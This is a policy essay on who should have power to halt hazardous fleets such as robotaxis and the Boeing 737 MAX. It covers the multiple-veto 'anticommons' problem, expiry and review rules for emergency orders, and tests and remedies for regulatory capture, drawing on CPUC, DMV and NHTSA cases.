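| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | 25 November 2020 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The first countries to ground the aircraft were right about the hazard. If they had needed American agreement, the aircraft would have flown for at least two more days, or about 2,500 flights at the rate before the grounding. The delay might have been longer, because the other groundings put pressure on the FAA, although the new evidence could also explain its decision.

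However, the 40 groundings were not all independent judgements. The regulators were reacting to the same two crashes, and most had no direct access to the investigation. Each new grounding also made it harder for the next country to let the planes fly. The halt was correct this time, but the same pressure could spread a mistaken one.

Regulators had copied one another in the other direction too. For decades, countries had followed the FAA's lead, according to Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*. Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX* reported that Canada had been criticized for following the United States closely. When every country follows one regulator, dozens of separate legal powers provide little more protection than one.

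Returning the aircraft to service took much longer than grounding it, and countries acted in nearly the opposite order. The United States lifted its order first, after about 20 months. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, airlines had to make the required corrections and train their pilots before flying the aircraft again. Brazil lifted its order a week later, according to ASDNews' *Boeing Responds to ANAC Approval to Resume 737 MAX Operations in Brazil* (2020).

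Canada took two months longer than the United States to clear the Boeing 737 Max and went beyond the American requirements, according to Business Traveler USA's *Canada Clears Boeing 737 Max to Resume Operations* (2021). The European Union and Britain followed a week after Canada, according to Flightradar24's *The status of the 737 MAX around the world*. China, the first to ground the aircraft, demanded proof that the changes were safe and gave no clear timetable, according to Caixin Global's *US Clears Boeing Max to Resume Flights* (2020). Its longer delay may have reflected caution, the trade dispute with the United States, or both.

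When any one authority can order a halt, a halt starts quickly but can be slow to end, because both countries must lift their orders before an aircraft can fly between them. Aviation can tolerate so many authorities with this power partly because each order has limited reach. China's decision kept the aircraft out of Chinese airspace but did not stop an airline from flying it between Miami and São Paulo.

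### How multiple vetoes cause paralysis

In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, the law professor Michael Heller uses the term *anticommons* for a resource with too many owners who can each block the others from using it. If they fail to cooperate, nobody can use it. A commons, such as a shared fishery, is instead overused because too many people have a right to use it. Heller developed the idea of the anticommons after seeing Moscow buildings stand empty in the 1990s while traders sold from kiosks in the street. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies.

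In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) turned this idea into a mathematical model of a car park. One person sells green permits, another sells red permits, and every driver needs both. Each seller sets a price to maximise their own income and ignores the customers the other seller loses when that price goes up.

Suppose 120 drivers would use the car park if it were free, and demand falls steadily to zero at a total price of $12. A single owner would charge $6, admit 60 cars and earn $360. Two sellers would each charge $4, so 40 drivers would pay the total of $8, and the sellers would earn $320 between them. Three sellers would each charge $3, admit 30 cars and earn $270 between them. With *n* sellers, total income is proportional to *n*/(*n* + 1)², which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

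Regulators can set conditions for approving a halt that work like prices, even though no money changes hands. Suppose three agencies must approve a suspension. One wants two more weeks of data, another wants a narrower order, and the third wants a promise that it will not have to defend the decision in court. Each condition may be sensible, but together they can leave a dangerous fleet running for months. Buchanan and Yoon note that officials often cannot profit from lifting a veto and may not want to, so they have less reason than two car-park owners to strike a deal.

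The same theory also counts against the any-one rule. If every agency can halt a robotaxi service alone, the service needs all of them to tolerate it, and the agencies can leave a useful service idle. Requiring unanimity to halt lets any agency block a halt, so a useful halt can go unused like the empty building. A government cannot use the model to decide whether to protect the service or the halt, because a veto can block a harmful project as well as a useful one.

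Vetoes also do not explain every failure to halt a system. In Austin, Waymo's cars kept running during the school bus dispute because no office had a power to halt them that it could use in time. Giving one office such a power would have helped more than removing a veto.

### Keeping many halting powers from deterring useful services

Companies can reasonably object that they will not build a service that dozens of officials can close. In the illustrative model, the chance that at least one of *n* authorities wrongly halts a safe fleet is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% with ten authorities and 99% with the 88 cities of Los Angeles County. The real figure would be lower because the cities would share some evidence, but a company might still decide to launch elsewhere. Residents would then lose any safety benefit the cars offered, and no regulator would have to explain the loss because there would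 be no order to challenge.

A strong halting power can also make deployment easier. A state that can stop a fleet within a day can reasonably let it start with less proof of safety than one that would need five weeks. A prompt halt might also protect an industry's reputation if it prevents a second serious crash.

The simplest way to reduce the harm from mistaken orders is to limit each order's reach. If a city's order covers only its own streets, a mistake by any one of the county's 88 cities can't shut down service across the whole county. This works less well when every car shares a software fault or when trips cross city boundaries.

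A short expiry also limits the damage from a mistaken halt. Suppose any one of three authorities may halt a fleet for 14 days, but a majority must vote to extend the order, and that a mistaken order without an expiry date would last 100 days. The table gives the average number of days a safe fleet would be off the road after each alarm, using the earlier error rates.

| Arrangement | Average days lost to false halts, per alarm |
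|---|---|
| One authority, no expiry | 5.0 |
| Any one of three, no expiry | 14.3 |
| Any one of three for 14 days, then a majority to extend | 2.6 |

The combined arrangement responds quickly to 97.3% of hazards and loses fewer days to false halts than a single authority would. Its weakness is that if no authority changed its mind during the 14 days, the majority would let almost one in five dangerous fleets back onto the road on day 15. The authorities should know more by then, but only if someone has been collecting evidence. The rules would also have to stop an authority from issuing a new 14-day order on the same facts, or it could keep renewing the halt indefinitely.

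Review by a higher body can prevent some premature returns to service. The first order could stay in force during the review, as a national ban does while the European Commission considers it under the AI Act. The review needs a deadline, since a slow one would prolong a temporary halt. The reviewers also need evidence that the first authority did not have, such as emergency call records or a test of the repaired software. If they only reread the operator's file, they will probably repeat the first authority's mistake.

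## Keeping the halting authority independent

A regulator that leaves a dangerous fleet running may be serving the fleet's owner. It may also be short of staff, bound by a slow procedure or unconvinced by the evidence, and outsiders often can't tell which. Allegations of regulatory capture are therefore hard to prove, so a government has to protect its halting authority from capture without waiting for proof.

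### Two tests for capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary criticized Stigler's central claim as too sweeping.

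Somebody gains from almost any decision, so Stigler's method of working out a regulation's purpose from who gained by it can make almost any decision look like regulatory capture. A regulator would look captured by Waymo if it let the company's cars onto freeways, or by Uber's drivers if it banned them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" directs away from the public interest and towards its own. An accuser must define the public interest in terms that evidence could prove wrong, then show that policy shifted away from it and that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused much of the shift. They compare a merely plausible accusation to learning that a murdered man had recently argued with his son, which is reason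 for the police to question the son but not enough for a jury to convict him.

A lenient decision is weak evidence that a regulator is captured, because honest regulators also sometimes fail to halt dangerous fleets. Suppose one regulator in ten is captured, and that captured regulators fail to halt a dangerous fleet 90% of the time, while honest ones fail 30% of the time. After one such failure, the chance that the regulator is captured rises from 10% to only 25%. Three failures in a row raise it to 75%, but only if all three fleets really were dangerous.

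Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *strong* capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no such regulation, from *weak* capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. A weakly captured regulator might halt dangerous fleets a few weeks late because companies influence it, but it would still be worth having. The sensible response is to reform it, whereas Stigler's followers have often recommended deregulation.

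### A former Cruise lawyer votes on Cruise

John Reynolds held several posts at the CPUC before becoming managing counsel at Cruise in 2019. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to the commission in December 2021, according to the CPUC's *Commissioner John Reynolds*. In August 2023 he voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

Before the vote, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2023) asked him to stand aside, as he had done the year before in a vote involving Cruise. The CPUC replied that he could vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. After the vote, the Teamsters (2023), a union that represents many professional drivers, accused the commission of being in the pocket of the technology companies.

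In a statement the CPUC released, Reynolds conceded that the agency did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but said he believed the cars could make roads safer. According to Consumer Watchdog, he also argued that safety was a matter for the DMV. He had a point, because the DMV licenses the driving, but it is odd to count safety benefits in favour of an approval while leaving the safety risks to another agency.

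The case still doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The CPUC had approved Cruise's first paid driverless service in 2022, apparently without Reynolds's vote, so it was already moving towards wider approval. At the August meeting he also supported the same expansion for Waymo, Cruise's main rival, which fits a general sympathy for the industry better than a favour to a former employer. There is no public evidence that Cruise sought his appointment or influenced his vote.

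His vote may have mattered, though. Mission Local reported that the commission approved each expansion three to one, with one commissioner absent. Without his vote, each would have had only two votes on a five-member commission, possibly too few to pass that day. Whatever his motives, San Franciscans had good reason to want someone else to cast that vote.

Newsom appointed Reynolds president of the CPUC, effective 9 March 2026 (CPUC, *President John Reynolds*). The Teamsters had called for his resignation in 2023, CalMatters (2026) reported. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, so his old job there now matters less than his general view of the industry.

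### Staff cuts at NHTSA

In February 2025 NHTSA laid off 4% of its roughly 800 staff as part of a government-wide cut to probationary employees, according to *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (Shepardson, 2025). Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff* reported that between 70 and 80 people were leaving, including those who took buyouts, and that the small team overseeing self-driving safety lost about half its members.

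Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, led the cuts as an adviser to President Trump while NHTSA had open investigations into Tesla. He had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology, according to Fortune (2025).

NHTSA called the cuts modest. It said it had kept the positions critical to safety and would enforce the law on all manufacturers, Just Auto reported. It also noted that it had grown by 30% under President Biden. By those figures, it had about 725 staff after the departures, still about 18% more than the roughly 615 it had before that growth. But total headcount is a poor guide to whether an agency that has lost half its specialists can judge driving software.

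This case comes closer to meeting the test than the vote on Cruise, because a person with a direct interest in weaker enforcement led the team that made the cuts. But evidence that his interest in Tesla caused the cuts is missing. Agencies across the government lost probationary staff, and NHTSA had set up its automation office only in 2023, so many of the office's employees were probably still on probation. A government-wide cut to probationary staff could have removed half the office's employees without anyone targeting it.

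In June 2025 NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rule, which Tesla had criticised, according to Transport Topics' *Musk Team Lays Off NHTSA Workers Overseeing Tesla*. But that October it opened a new investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software. The public record supports the claim that there was a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that NHTSA began protecting Tesla.

### Agencies that promote what they police

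In 2022, the CPUC issued its first driverless deployment permit, to Cruise. Alice Reynolds, then the agency's president, called it "another exciting step for our autonomous vehicle program". An agency that runs a programme has a stake in its success, and a halt can look like an admission of failure. Wuhan has a similar conflict because its rules give the city the job of promoting the industry it polices.

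The US transport department is in a similar position. Axios reports that the Trump administration is rewriting standards to allow cars without steering wheels or pedals, while NHTSA, part of the department, is trying to stop robotaxis from interfering with emergency crews.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a double mandate counts as capture only if the industry obtained it. If elected lawmakers decided that growth is in the public interest, an official who favours growth is doing what they asked. But the effect on halts can be much the same as under capture, because a company has little need to lobby an agency that already wants its fleet to grow.

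### Pressure to stop a safe fleet

Rivals and unions may also want a halt for reasons other than safety. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. As Stigler explained, a truck serving two stations competed with the railway. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so concern for the roads cannot explain the difference. Stigler also found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where the average rail journey was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less.

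His example suggests checking whether a halt targets a hazard or a competitor. California's freeway order targets a hazard, because it covers the type of road where Waymo's cars entered work zones and leaves the rest of the service running. Uber's proposal that every network must mix robotaxis with human drivers is harder to defend as a safety measure, since hiring people to drive other cars doesn't improve the robotaxis. New Jersey's bill falls somewhere in between. The extra sensors it requires might prevent crashes, but the requirement also shuts out Tesla without testing how well its cars drive.

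Unions often combine arguments about jobs and safety. In August 2026 the Teamsters (2026) sued the California DMV over its rules for heavy driverless trucks, alleging that the agency had avoided a legally required study of the economic effects and had failed to consider the danger to other motorists. Both complaints may be valid, but they call for different remedies. If a court blocked the trucks because the DMV had not studied jobs, the ruling would not establish whether the trucks were dangerous.

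Carpenter and Moss accept that a union can capture a regulator. The standard of proof should be the same as for a company. A union's motive doesn't make its evidence wrong. When the Teamsters condemned the August 2023 vote, they cited nearly 70 incidents that San Francisco had reported and the advice of its fire chief. Within days of the vote, Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews.

### Remedies and their effect on speed

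Most remedies for capture need not delay an emergency order, provided that lawmakers do not turn them into extra steps before it.

| Remedy | Precedent | Effect on how fast a halt starts |
|---|---|---|
| Separating promotion from safety | The split of the Atomic Energy Commission | None |
| Independent technical staff | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Faster |
| Cooling-off rules | The federal ethics pledge of 2009 | None, unless too few officials remain to vote |
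| Separate investigators | The National Transportation Safety Board | None, unless the regulator waits for their report |
| Automatic triggers | The US bank capital rules of 1991 | Faster |
| Published reasons | The DMV's announcement of Cruise's suspension | None, if a short notice is enough |
| A second authority | California's DMV and CPUC | Faster if either can act alone, slower if both must agree |

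**Separating promotion from safety.** The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when Congress gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most of its other work to another agency. A state could likewise leave attracting robotaxi companies to its economic development office. But a regulator can lose its promotional duties and still depend on the industry. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mission in 1996, yet two decades later Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

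**Independent technical staff.** The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the companies they inspect. For robotaxis, the equivalent would be government engineers who can read a fleet's software logs without relying on the company's summary. They would still need to talk to the company. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a model in which insulating officials completely is not generally best, because an industry's attempts to influence them can also supply useful information.

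The regulator's weakness is funding. Companies can outbid the government for engineers, and an administration can cut engineering posts, as happened at NHTSA. The NRC has some protection because industry fees pay for most of its budget. If a regulator charged a fee for each robotaxi in service, it would lose income whenever it halted a fleet. Charging for each permit, including suspended ones, would avoid this.

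**Cooling-off rules.** California law generally bars officials from decisions that materially affect anyone who paid them in the previous 12 months. That rule would have kept Reynolds out of a vote on Cruise in mid-2022, but not the one in August 2023, almost 20 months after his appointment. The restriction in the ethics pledge that President Obama introduced for federal appointees in 2009 lasted two years and would have covered both.

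A longer period excludes some of the people who understand the technology best. It also doesn't address officials who hope to work for a company later, so a government needs a separate rule for officials who leave. One of the five commissioners was absent in August 2023, so if another had stood aside, only three would have been left to vote. An emergency power is therefore safer with a single official who has a named deputy than with a small board.

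The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began inside the transport department in 1967. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, partly because it might have to criticise the department's own agencies. The board can tell the public whether a regulator missed a hazard, but its full investigations commonly take a year or more and it cannot enforce its recommendations. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the board recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from companies testing driverless cars, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. The board's independence is also incomplete, since President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

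**Automatic triggers.** In the 1980s American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, at great cost to taxpayers. A 1991 law therefore requires regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls, and normally to close the bank within 90 days of its capital becoming critically low. A similar rule for robotaxis might suspend a company's freeway driving once its cars had entered three active work zones in a month, until the regulator had reviewed the cause. If the rule counted each car separately, it would have stopped Waymo on 5 November 2026, six days before the DMV did.

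Banks have some control over the capital they report, and it often falls too late to prevent large losses. A robotaxi company would similarly control much of the count of its cars' entries into work zones, and it would have a reason to classify an entry as something else. A fixed number also penalises growth. Suppose a safe fleet averages one entry a month, and that entries occur independently. By chance alone, it would have three or more in about 8% of months. If the fleet doubled in size and drove just as well, that would rise to 32%. The trigger should therefore depend on how many work zones the cars encounter.

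An automatic rule can also favour the company. Michael Brooks (2026), head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, described one to Congress. Under a proposed Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a vehicle's exemption from safety standards would take effect automatically if NHTSA took more than a year to decide on it. Cutting the agency's staff would then make approvals more likely.

**Published reasons.** The DMV's freeway order took effect on 11 November 2026, but a spokesperson did not give KQED the reasons until 17 November. In 2023, the DMV announced Cruise's suspension the day it took effect.

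The order bound Waymo from the start, so the six days of silence did not delay the halt, but they did prevent outsiders from checking it. The DMV could have weakened the order under pressure from Waymo, or issued it to please a competitor, and nobody outside would have known to ask. There is no sign that either happened. The DMV also acted faster against Waymo than it had against Cruise or Pony.ai, which would be surprising if it were protecting the company.

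There are reasons to hold back footage or software details for a few days, but they don't justify concealing that the order exists. A company may want to correct factual errors before the news damages its reputation, officials may issue orders more readily if they don't have to defend them on television the same evening, and some of the evidence may be confidential. A same-day notice could give the legal ground, the roads affected and a sentence on the incidents, with the fuller evidence to follow by a set date.

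A regulator can publish before it knows the final repair. In its letter on Waymo's June 2026 recall, NHTSA said the remedy was still under development.

Decisions to leave a fleet running are the most likely to reveal capture by an operator, and publishing only the orders would miss them. A regulator could also publish a short explanation whenever it receives a credible warning and decides against a halt. Officials might respond with stock phrases, but outsiders could still look for a pattern in the record. Another essay in ProMarket proposes auditing agencies' decisions against an agreed index of capture, but admits that no such index exists and that unbiased auditors are scarce.

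Soon after the CPUC's vote in August 2023, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Even if the industry had captured the CPUC, the DMV could still have acted as a second authority. But California's governor appoints both the CPUC's commissioners and the DMV's director, so pressure on the governor could influence both agencies.

A city or the federal government would be less exposed to that pressure, though taxi drivers might put more pressure on a city. Brooks objected that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would strip states and cities of their powers and leave the public dependent on NHTSA's slow defect procedure. He compared the safety cases it relies on to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The version introduced in February would let NHTSA request a safety case, but a state that had lost its power to order a halt would still have to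 wait for NHTSA to act on it.
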